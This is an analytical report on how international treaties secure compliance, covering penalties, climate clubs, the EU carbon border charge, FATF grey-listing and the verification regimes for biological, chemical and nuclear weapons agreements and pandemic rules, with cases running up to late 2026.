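Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but argue that most treaties require little. They imagine a school official who attends concerts after her district has cut rehearsals by 75%. She hears few mistakes and concludes that rehearsals don't matter, but the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Governments can likewise avoid treaties they would be tempted to break. Chayes and Chayes themselves give the example of the whaling convention, whose members kept fully to quotas that were too high, and the whale population crashed.

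Downs and colleagues also show why deeper treaties need stronger penalties. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. If one cheats, the other punishes it by raising tariffs again for a while. An agreement to cut tariffs by 5% needs a punishment lasting two periods. Even a permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal.

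Both sides expect compliance rates to be high, so those rates can't settle this dispute. Chayes and Chayes doubt that anyone could measure overall compliance. They ask how a researcher would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Downs and colleagues looked for other evidence.

| Evidence | Expected if states mainly lack means or clear rules | Expected if states mainly lack incentives | What Downs and colleagues found |
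|---|---|---|---|
| Treaties without penalties | Many require large changes | Most require small changes | Mostly small changes, with some exceptions |
| Violations | Mostly unintended | Often deliberate | Deliberate breaches of naval limits between the world wars |
| Rules that become stricter | No need for stronger penalties | Penalties become stronger too | Stronger penalties in world trade and the European Union |

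The US–Soviet arms agreement SALT II would have let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50–70%. Under the naval treaty of the 1920s, Japan and Italy each built a cruiser 20% larger than announced, and unclear wording does not easily explain this. Under earlier world trade rules, a state that lost a dispute could block the ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once in almost 50 years. After the deeper trade deal of 1994, the World Trade Organization (WTO) made authorisation of retaliation automatic unless every member objected.

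This evidence favours Downs and colleagues, but some of it does not fit their argument. The START treaty cut American and Soviet warheads by about 40% without providing for penalties. Downs and colleagues give this case less weight because the Soviet system was collapsing, so some of the cuts might have happened anyway. But a sceptic could dismiss almost any counterexample by saying that the same outcome might have happened without the treaty.

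### What do evaluations of treaties show?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews 224 studies that measured a treaty's effects, drawn from a search of 24,096 records. Only 82 gave enough detail for the researchers to combine their results. One of the researchers told Nautilus that the analysis covered 53 treaties. Trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects. Environmental, human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security treaties had no significant effect in the intended direction.

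The researchers also compared four features of treaty design: enforcement, complaint procedures, oversight and transparency. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was associated with better results, according to the team's own summary, Global Strategy Lab's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*. That is discouraging for pledge-and-review, which relies heavily on transparency.

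But states are more likely to attach penalties to some kinds of treaties than to others. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* points out that WTO members exchange trade concessions, so each has a stake in whether the others comply. Each can also withdraw its own concessions if others don't comply. Human rights treaties involve no such exchange. The exchange of concessions may therefore explain both why trade treaties work and why they have penalties.

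Suppose, for example, that ten trade treaties all succeed, eight of them with penalties, and ten human rights treaties all fail, two of them with penalties. Treaties with penalties would then succeed 80% of the time and those without them only 20%, which would be misleading because penalties made no difference in either field. Hoffman and colleagues planned from the start to compare results by field as well as by enforcement, but with only 53 treaties in six fields, each comparison rests on few cases.

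The bias can also make penalties look less useful than they are, if governments reserve them for the hardest commitments. A lack of significant results doesn't prove that a treaty failed, and Poirier and Hoffman caution in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that researchers have not studied many treaties enough.

### How did the Montreal Protocol combine threats and help?

The Montreal Protocol banned its members from importing ozone-destroying chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later from exporting to them. It also restricted imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, countries that stayed out had fewer places to buy or sell these goods.

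In the ten-state example, a state gains 31.5 by leaving an agreement that includes everyone. If it also lost 4 in trade with each of the nine remaining members, it would lose 36 in total and so would stay. The threat to cut off trade is believable if members lose little by carrying it out. Under the Montreal Protocol, members only had to stop trading a small group of goods with non-members, which also reduced competition for their own producers.

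In 1990, the parties also created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay developing countries' agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Developing countries had ten more years to meet the targets. China and India joined only after the parties had agreed to create the fund, which suggests that the trade ban alone had not been enough.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could also tighten its rules quickly. The 1987 text required industrial countries only to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the late 1990s. In 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline to 1996. A two-thirds majority that includes most developed and most developing countries can speed up the schedule for a listed chemical, and the decision binds every party without a new ratification. Under the Paris Agreement, a single determined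 government can block a decision.

A committee of ten parties deals with countries that fall behind. A country can report its own difficulties. The usual response is a plan and practical help, but the parties can also suspend the country's trading rights. Russia warned in 1995 that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The parties restricted its exports of the listed chemicals, while foreign donors paid to close its factories, and Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000. Since Russia received both help and a penalty, the case doesn't show which mattered more.

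Every UN member has joined the Montreal Protocol, and the world has phased out about 98% of ozone-destroying chemicals. In 2022, a UN-backed scientific panel expected the ozone layer to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica.

There was a serious breach of the treaty, however. In 2018, researchers led by Stephen Montzka of the US agency NOAA reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about 25% since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers later traced roughly half of the increase to eastern China. Investigators found Chinese factories using CFC-11 to make insulating foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. China tightened its controls, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen sharply.

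The factories broke the rules for profit, but China's government may have lacked control over them and not intended to cheat, so both explanations of non-compliance apply. The case also shows that it is risky to judge compliance from governments' own reports. Scientists discovered the breach by measuring the gas in the air, and even that took several years.

Other features made the ozone problem easier than climate change. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and some could profit from selling substitutes. Downs and colleagues considered the treaty shallow, because most of the early cuts came before ratification. That criticism fits the 1987 targets better than the complete phase-out that followed. The emission cuts under the Kigali Amendment are further evidence for the Montreal design, but they don't show how much of the effect came from trade restrictions and how much from aid.

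### Why did Kyoto's penalty fail?

Kyoto's penalty was easier to escape. A country that exceeded its emissions allowance for 2008–2012 had to make up the excess plus 30% in the next period, and lost the right to sell allowances to other countries. A country that emitted 10 million tonnes too much would receive 13 million tonnes less next time. But governments still had to negotiate the next allowances, so the country could ask for 13 million tonnes more, refuse a new target or leave the treaty.

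Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol before anyone could apply the penalty for missing its target. It had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2010 they were about 17% above the 1990 level. The government announced the withdrawal in December 2011, and its environment minister said that staying would mean spending about C$14 billion on foreign credits. The withdrawal took effect a year later.

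All 36 countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol with emissions targets formally complied, but there is little sign that the protocol changed their emissions. Nine of them emitted more than their targets allowed and covered the difference with credits, as the protocol permitted. Russia, Ukraine and other former communist countries had large surpluses of emissions allowances because their industries had collapsed in the 1990s.

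### Could a climate club persuade countries to join?

A club is a group of states that reserves a benefit for those that meet its standard. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, proposed one whose members would each charge at least an agreed price for carbon dioxide emissions and put the same tariff on all imports from non-members. He modelled 15 countries and regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff.

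The table shows his example of the choice facing the United States when the other high-income countries have joined. The carbon price is $25 a tonne, and the figures are in billions of dollars a year.

| | No tariff: join | No tariff: stay out | 4% tariff: join | 4% tariff: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of cutting emissions | −11.9 | −0.3 | −11.9 | −0.3 |
| Climate damage avoided | 10.7 | 7.3 | 10.7 | 7.3 |
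| Effect of tariffs | 0 | 0 | 36.7 | −15.6 |
| **Total** | **−1.2** | **7.0** | **35.5** | **−8.6** |

The United States is $8.2 billion better off outside the club if there is no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off inside if there is one. Most of that change comes from the $36.7 billion it gains by taxing imports from countries still outside, and this gain disappears once everyone has joined. Even then, a member has a reason to stay, because it would face tariffs if it left.

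In Nordhaus's simulations, no region joined the coalition without a tariff on non-members. Even when he started the model with the Kyoto Protocol's original members, the coalition always collapsed without a tariff. Higher tariffs brought in more regions, but they worked best when the carbon price was modest.

| Carbon price per tonne | Emissions cut if everyone joins | What tariffs achieve |
|---|---|---|
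| $12.50 | 9% | Full participation with a tariff of about 2% or more |
| $25 | 18% | Full participation with a tariff of about 2% or more |
| $50 | 36% | Over 90% of the possible gains with a tariff of 5% or more |
| $100 | 72% | Not everyone joins, even with a 10% tariff |

The cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price, while the cost of facing a given tariff stays the same. At $100 and medium tariffs, so few regions join that the average carbon price worldwide is lower than with a $50 target. Carbon-intensive economies are the least likely to join. Across all the combinations with a tariff, Canada joins in 88% of cases, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%. Bourany (2024) also finds, in a later model, that a larger club requires a lower carbon tax. Penalties therefore ease the trade-off between broad and deep agreements but don't remove it. The earlier model uses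 data from 2011, and cheaper clean energy since then should make deep cuts easier to agree on.

Nordhaus's proposal depends heavily on outsiders not retaliating. He wants governments to amend trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, but they would have to agree to this. He also assumes that small tariffs make the country that charges them richer, which is no longer true if its trading partners impose tariffs in return. He warns that the danger to the trading system is serious.

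### What can Europe's carbon border charge show?

The closest existing measure to a climate club is the European Union's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism, which covers imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. The EU introduced it mainly to stop companies from moving production to countries with weaker climate rules, not to recruit club members.

Importers have to buy certificates for the emissions released in making their goods, at the price EU producers pay. ETV Bharat's *Why Some Indian Exporters Have To Pay Europe For Carbon Emissions* (2026) puts that price at about €70–80 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Suppose making a tonne of steel releases 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At €75, the charge would be €150, before an adjustment for the free allowances that EU producers still receive. If the manufacturer had already paid €10 per tonne of carbon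 dioxide at home, the charge would fall to €130. A foreign government can therefore collect some of this money itself by introducing its own carbon price.

The EU's carbon charge has applied to imports since 1 January 2026, but nobody has paid it yet. Certificates go on sale in February 2027, and the first declarations are due by 30 September 2027 (Das, 2026, *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure*). It is too early to measure the charge's effect on emissions.

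Nordhaus expects such charges to induce few countries to join, because they affect only the carbon in traded goods. For example, coal power is a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity. India's exports that are exposed to the charges are worth only 0.2% of its GDP.

Still, that figure may understate the pressure on India. ETV Bharat reports that the charge covers about a tenth of India's exports to the EU. The Indian Express' *US begins probe into EU’s carbon border tax* (2026) cites an Indian think tank's estimate that the charge will amount to a 20–35% tax on some metal products. If that rate applied to all the covered goods, it would equal a 2–3.5% tariff on everything India sells to the EU, within the range that Nordhaus tested. But exporters could avoid much of the cost without India cutting its emissions, by sending their cleanest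 products to Europe and selling the rest elsewhere.

Some governments are adapting to the charge. India and the EU are discussing how India's carbon pricing will count towards it. The United Kingdom wants to link its carbon market to Europe's so that each side exempts the other, according to the Ukrainian news report *Індія кинула виклик Євросоюзу* (24tv.ua, 2026).

Many governments also object to the EU's carbon border charge, and India and South Africa have repeatedly criticised the EU for acting unilaterally. Alfonso Medinilla writes in *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, 2026) that many people see the charge as unfair to developing countries and a limit on their industrial growth. But he adds that countries with cheap renewable power could gain an advantage in the European market.

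The United States has more power to push back. In October 2026, the US Trade Representative opened an investigation, often a first step towards retaliation. The agency objected that the EU uses deliberately high estimates for companies without verified emissions data and accepts only EU-accredited verifiers. The EU had already promised Washington more flexibility in 2025. Its trade deal with India could extend the same concessions to Indian exporters, so pressure from one large partner can weaken the charge for others.

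The EU has not backed down so far. On 1 December 2026, its governments and parliament provisionally agreed to strengthen the charge (Council of the EU, *Carbon border adjustment mechanism*, 2026). But the dispute with Washington shows that Nordhaus's assumption of no retaliation is unrealistic.

### Can peer review have a market cost?

Penalties don't have to come from governments. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Experts from other countries review each country's laws and how well they work in practice. If the problems are serious, the FATF can put the country on a public "grey list" while the country carries out an agreed plan. A separate blacklist names the most dangerous cases.

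Banks use these lists to judge risk, so companies from a listed country may face more checks, delays and costs. The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) says that US banks do not have to apply stricter checks to every customer connected with a grey-listed country. Much of the penalty therefore depends on how cautious banks choose to be. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Some listed countries might have lost investment anyway, because the weaknesses that got them listed could also worry investors.

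Countries can leave the list by completing their plans and passing an inspection visit. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco did so in October 2026. The FATF also warned Vietnam that it would consider further steps unless its progress improved by February 2027, as reported in The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026).

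The FATF's review process is much stronger than peer review under the Paris Agreement because it judges every country against the same standards, and reviewers can conclude that a country's efforts are inadequate. Even if investors cared about the results of a Paris review, they would learn little from a finding that a country was on course to meet an easy pledge.

Market pressure has limits too. Iran and North Korea have spent years on the FATF's blacklist, but sanctions had already cut them off from most international banking, so they had less to lose. Other countries lack the means to comply, as Chayes and Chayes would expect. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that 84% of the ratings given to the least developed countries were for low effectiveness. The FATF has agreed to give such countries more support and to tailor their assessments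 to their most urgent risks, without changing its standards.

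## How have nuclear, chemical, biological and pandemic agreements been checked?

Countries' own reports did not reveal the illegal use of CFC-11. Agreements on weapons and disease have the same weakness, because a government that violates an agreement has little reason to report it. The table runs from agreements that rely on governments to report on themselves to those that allow foreign inspectors in.

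| Agreement | In force | How members check one another | Can inspectors enter a site the state never declared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | Annual reports | No inspectors |
| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Since 1996 | Reports and peer review every three years | No inspectors |
| International Health Regulations | Since 2007 (current version) | Annual self-assessment and voluntary expert visits | No inspectors |
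| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Since 1970 | Routine inspection of nuclear material | Sometimes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Since 1997 | Routine inspection, and inspection on demand | Yes, if another member asks |
| New START (United States and Russia) | 2011–2026 | Short-notice inspection of nuclear bases | No |

### Self-reporting on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans its 189 members from developing, producing or keeping biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can call for consultations or ask the UN Security Council to investigate, though any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The treaty has no international organisation to run it, only a support office with four posts, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development,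 Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Rhodes and Kemp report that the body overseeing the chemical weapons ban has about 500 staff.

The ban is also hard to check because it depends on purpose. The treaty allows materials such as anthrax only for permitted purposes and in amounts that fit those purposes (CBW Events, *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026). A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and much of the same equipment could make a weapon, so an inspector who found anthrax would still have to work out what it was for.

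The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention and broke it almost at once. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on weapons based on anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had little proof of the programme until Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. In 1994, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson showed that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

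In 1986, BWC members agreed to exchange annual reports called confidence-building measures. These now cover research centres, biological defence work, disease outbreaks, relevant laws, vaccine factories and past weapons programmes. The Soviet Union submitted reports from the start but left out its weapons programme, which was still running.

For most of the treaty's history, fewer than half of its members submitted a report in any year. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024. The 2025 total had reached 117 by December, the sixth record in a row (CBW Events, 2025). Those 117 reports came from 62% of the members.

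States broadly agree that the reports contain too little detail, so even full participation would not make them a test of compliance. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC confidence building measures*, also point to doubts about accuracy, a lack of analysis and restricted access to many reports. Compiling the reports may be most useful domestically, because it forces ministries to find out which laboratories they are responsible for.

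In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of illegal military work in Ukrainian laboratories. BWC members held a formal consultative meeting but reached no common conclusion. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, quotes an American complaint that Russia had circulated its own draft conclusions on the first day. Russia then asked the Security Council to investigate. Only China voted with it, while the United States, the United Kingdom and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. The treaty had no inspectors whom members could send to the laboratories.

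Governments had tried to create an inspection system in the 1990s. Under a draft protocol, states would have declared relevant sites and accepted random visits, and any member could have requested an investigation. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats while exposing biodefence work and trade secrets. The talks ran by consensus, and according to CBW Events (2025), they could have continued without that rule.

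Iraq's experience partly supports both sides of that argument. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far more access than the protocol would have given them, yet Iraq denied having an offensive biological programme for four years. The inspectors established that it had imported tens of tonnes of bacterial growth medium, much more than its hospitals could use, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted producing biological agents for weapons. Inspectors can therefore detect such a programme from its supplies, but in Iraq they needed years and were backed by UN sanctions.

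Verification returned to the BWC's agenda in 2022, when members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the text of its report, some of it only informally. That figure overstates how close they are to a deal, because every agreed passage lapses if the whole report fails. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions. Exporting countries want to keep their right to refuse sales of biological materials and equipment, while importers want to be able to challenge refusals. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes this issue as deeply contested.

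On verification, members agree only that the 2027 review conference should set up another working group. The United States wants that group to concentrate on the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many others want it to cover more of the treaty, and some of them want that to include the promise to share technology. American delegates also raised questions about the words "legally binding". China, by contrast, called in November 2025 for a binding protocol with verification, as CBW Events (2025) reported. The current working group's last session was due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026. Even if that session fully succeeded, the BWC would still have no inspectors for years.

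Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared in the 1970s, and CBW Events gives the treaty a major part of the credit. But armies may also have avoided these weapons because germs are hard to control on a battlefield. Nobody can count secret programmes, either.

### Peer review of nuclear safety

Under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, negotiated after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, each member reports to the others every three years on how it regulates its civil nuclear power plants. The other members send written questions and then discuss the answers with that country's officials at a meeting in Vienna. The convention does not provide for plant inspections or penalize countries that ignore other members' advice.

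Japan had been through several of these reviews before a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011. The plant's operator had prepared for a tsunami of less than six metres, but the water rose to about 14 metres and three reactors melted down. Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the same ministry that promoted nuclear power, although the convention requires an effective separation between the two roles. Reviewers could see this arrangement but could not make the government change it. In 2007, foreign experts visiting at Japan's invitation had also advised it to clarify the regulator's role. A parliamentary inquiry later blamed the accident on collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner.

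After the accident, members revised the guidelines for their reports. Switzerland also proposed a binding amendment that would have required safer designs for new plants and upgrades to old ones. The United States and Russia were among the countries that opposed it. In February 2015, members adopted the amendment's aims in a declaration with no legal force.

The European Union organised a stricter review of its own. In 2011 and 2012, regulators in 17 countries, including Switzerland and Ukraine, put their reactors through the same "stress tests". Teams from other countries then examined the results and visited some plants. They found improvements to make almost everywhere. Because all the regulators had used the same tests, the teams could compare plants across countries, which is much harder with the reports submitted in Vienna.

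### Did pandemic evaluations predict anything?

After SARS, WHO members rewrote the International Health Regulations. A government must now tell the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak could become an international emergency. The WHO can ask a government to confirm news reports, but its experts cannot enter a country without permission.

The WHO first learned of the Covid-19 outbreak on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission. China confirmed on 20 January that the disease was spreading between people, and the WHO declared an international emergency ten days later. An international team studying the origins of the virus did not reach Wuhan until January 2021, and its members said that China withheld raw data on early patients.

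The regulations also require countries to build laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency services. Governments originally graded their own progress. The West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 showed how unprepared some countries were, and in 2016 the WHO introduced a voluntary Joint External Evaluation. The government scores itself first, then foreign experts visit for about a week, question officials and agree on scores from 1 to 5 in 19 areas. More than 100 countries had taken part by the time Covid-19 spread.

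High scores did not predict how well countries would cope with COVID-19. The United States ranked first in the 2019 Global Health Security Index, which is separate from the external evaluations, yet more than a million Americans died of the disease. In a 2022 *Lancet* study of 177 countries and territories, the COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators found that neither the index nor the external evaluations had a meaningful link to infection rates or to the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people was a better guide to infection rates.

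A later study by Ledesma and colleagues, in *BMJ Global Health* (2023), was more favourable to the index. After adjusting for the age of each population and for unreported deaths, it found that countries with higher scores had fewer excess deaths. Poor countries often missed Covid deaths, which had made them look more successful than they were. This result supports only the index, not the external evaluations. Both systems mainly measure whether a country has the means to respond, and cannot establish in advance whether its leaders will act quickly or its people will follow advice.

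### The pandemic agreement and its missing annex

WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but no country can join it until governments agree on an annex on sharing pathogens. The annex is meant to set up a common system to which countries would quickly send samples and genetic sequences of dangerous germs. In return, they would receive a share of the vaccines and treatments that companies develop from them.

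The exchange is meant to solve a problem seen in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sharing samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus because it expected companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. The annex would give such a country an incentive to report an outbreak, which the health regulations require but do not reward.

WHO negotiators missed their May 2026 deadline for agreeing on pathogen access and benefit sharing. The new deadline is the World Health Assembly in May 2027, unless members call a special session earlier, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*. A seventh round of talks in July 2026 also ended without agreement. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Developing countries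 object that nobody could then tell which company had used a sequence and owed something in return. Negotiators scheduled an eighth round for September.

### How do nuclear safeguards work?

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a model for some proposals to govern AI, carries out these checks. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the work includes accounting for material, examining the design of facilities and visiting sites to confirm what the state has declared.

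Nuclear material accounting compares the amount a plant should hold with the amount inspectors measure. In an invented example, a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships out 7,900 kg, so it should have 600 kg left. If inspectors measure 592 kg, then 8 kg is missing, which is the amount the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. But a 1% error in measuring the 8,000 kg received would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at large plants therefore also use cameras and seals to show whether anyone has moved material.

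These methods cover only the material that a state declares. Before 1991, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors did not enter. After the Gulf War, the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying away enrichment equipment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Over the following years they uncovered and dismantled the programme.

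IAEA members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to the basic safeguards. A state that accepts it has to describe its whole nuclear industry, from uranium mines to factories for centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take dust samples that may reveal undeclared work. More than 140 states have brought the protocol into force, but a state that wants to hide something can decline to join.

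Inspectors in North Korea found signs of a false declaration even under the basic rules. North Korea declared in 1992 that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but laboratory analysis of samples indicated that it had done so several times, so it probably had more. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994 until 2002, when it expelled the inspectors. It left the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Governments had failed to prevent this despite 13 years' warning from safeguards.

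### What do inspectors know about Iran?

In 2002 an exiled opposition group, rather than inspectors, revealed Iran's secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran later accepted strict limits under a 2015 agreement with six major powers, and inspectors confirmed that it was keeping to the main ones. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later.

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's governing board found that Iran had broken its safeguards obligations by failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined the attacks. Before the attacks, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That stock contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in bombs. The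 IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235 as enough for one weapon, so the stock could supply about ten weapons if enriched further.

Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's ambassador to the IAEA said the bombing had made safe access "materially impossible". Inspectors were due to visit a newly declared enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day Israel attacked, and they still don't know exactly where it is. A second war broke out in February 2026. By November, the Bushehr power plant was the only site inspectors had recently been able to visit. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* quotes the agency as admitting that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. Verification has failed, but that does not prove that Iran is building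 a bomb.

The IAEA's rules require its board to report such a breach to the Security Council but set no deadline. The board put off the report three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026), before voting for it on 9 September 2026 by 23 to three, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

### Why did the 2026 nuclear review conference fail?

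NPT members also meet about every five years to review the whole treaty, including the nuclear powers' promise to disarm, which no inspector checks. The 2026 conference in New York ended on 22 May without an agreed text. Its president, Vietnam's UN ambassador Do Hung Viet, did not put the eight-page draft forward because he saw no consensus.

The 2026 NPT Review Conference failed in large part because of a dispute over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping the sentence, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Iran rejected it and objected that negotiators had removed a passage condemning the attacks on its nuclear sites. To win support, negotiators had already weakened the draft by cutting expressions of concern about North Korea and a call for the United States and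 Russia to negotiate new limits on their arsenals, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

The 11th Review Conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) was the third in a row to end without an agreed final text. The United States blocked the text in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia blocked it in 2022 over a Ukrainian nuclear plant that it had occupied. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, concludes that these conferences should not focus on regional disputes. The treaty and its inspections continue without an agreed text, but the parties have not agreed on a collective assessment of one another's conduct since 2010.

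### Inspection on demand: chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the most demanding checks of any global arms treaty. Its 193 members must declare any chemical weapons and destroy them while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch. Inspectors also visit civilian factories that handle chemicals with military uses. Eight states declared about 72,000 tonnes in total. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023, 11 years after the treaty's final deadline.

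A member that suspects a secret stockpile can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if 31 of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. Inspectors may arrive with as little as 12 hours' notice and watch the site's exits, but the state can delay their entry for up to 108 hours and cover sensitive equipment.

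No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal how it learned of the site. The accused could claim that inspectors had cleared it if they found nothing, and it might also demand an inspection in return. In 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. A few months later, someone used a Novichok nerve agent against a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Britain asked the OPCW to identify the poison but did not request an inspection in Russia.

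Syria stayed out of the convention until 2013, when an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, then agreed a deal with Russia under which Syria joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Other countries helped to remove these by June 2014, in the middle of a civil war. But Syria's declaration was incomplete, and its forces went on to attack civilians with chlorine and sarin. For years, OPCW staff found inconsistencies in the declaration and could ask Syria to explain them, but they could not establish how much it was hiding.

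### Counting warheads under New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile. Each side therefore gave the other a list of its missiles, bombers and warheads twice a year, and could make up to 18 inspections a year to check the other's list. Inspectors chose a base at short notice and picked one missile. The hosts opened the missile's nose, keeping the warheads covered to hide their design, and the inspectors counted them. A state that put extra warheads on many of its missiles ran a real risk of discovery.

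The United States and Russia carried out 328 inspections under New START before the Covid-19 pandemic interrupted them in March 2020. In August 2022, during its war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let them resume, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty. Russia said it would still respect the limits, but the United States had lost its best means of checking. New START expired in February 2026. The two countries hold about 90% of the world's 12,241 nuclear warheads, according to a January 2025 SIPRI count cited by Geo News.

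### What did inspection add to reporting?

Inspectors have been good at checking what states declare. They watched the destruction of chemical weapons stockpiles, and they used their own measurements to find that North Korea's nuclear declaration was false. Reports under the Biological Weapons Convention have never exposed a violation in a comparable way.

The first decisive information about secret programmes usually came from outside the inspection system: a Soviet defector, an Iranian exile group and the victims of an attack in Syria. Inspectors then followed up these suspicions and produced evidence that other countries could examine. They were most effective in Iraq after 1991, where they could go anywhere, but Iraq had accepted those terms after losing a war.

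Inspection also makes it harder to cheat unnoticed. A government that wants to divert its declared material has to deceive the inspectors or expel them, and expelling them would alert other governments. Inspectors can also clear a state of suspicion, if other governments accept their findings. In March 2003 the IAEA reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq. The United States and its allies invaded later that month, and their own investigators afterwards confirmed there had been none.

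### What happened when the great powers disagreed?

Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can impose economic sanctions or use force. Both can refer a serious breach to the Security Council, so the response has depended on its permanent members.

| Breach | Did the permanent members agree? | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea refuses inspection, 1993 | Partly; China abstained | Asked it to reconsider leaving the NPT |
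| Iran's undeclared nuclear work, 2006 | Yes | Ordered it to stop enrichment, then imposed sanctions |
| North Korea tests a bomb, 2006 | Yes | Imposed sanctions |
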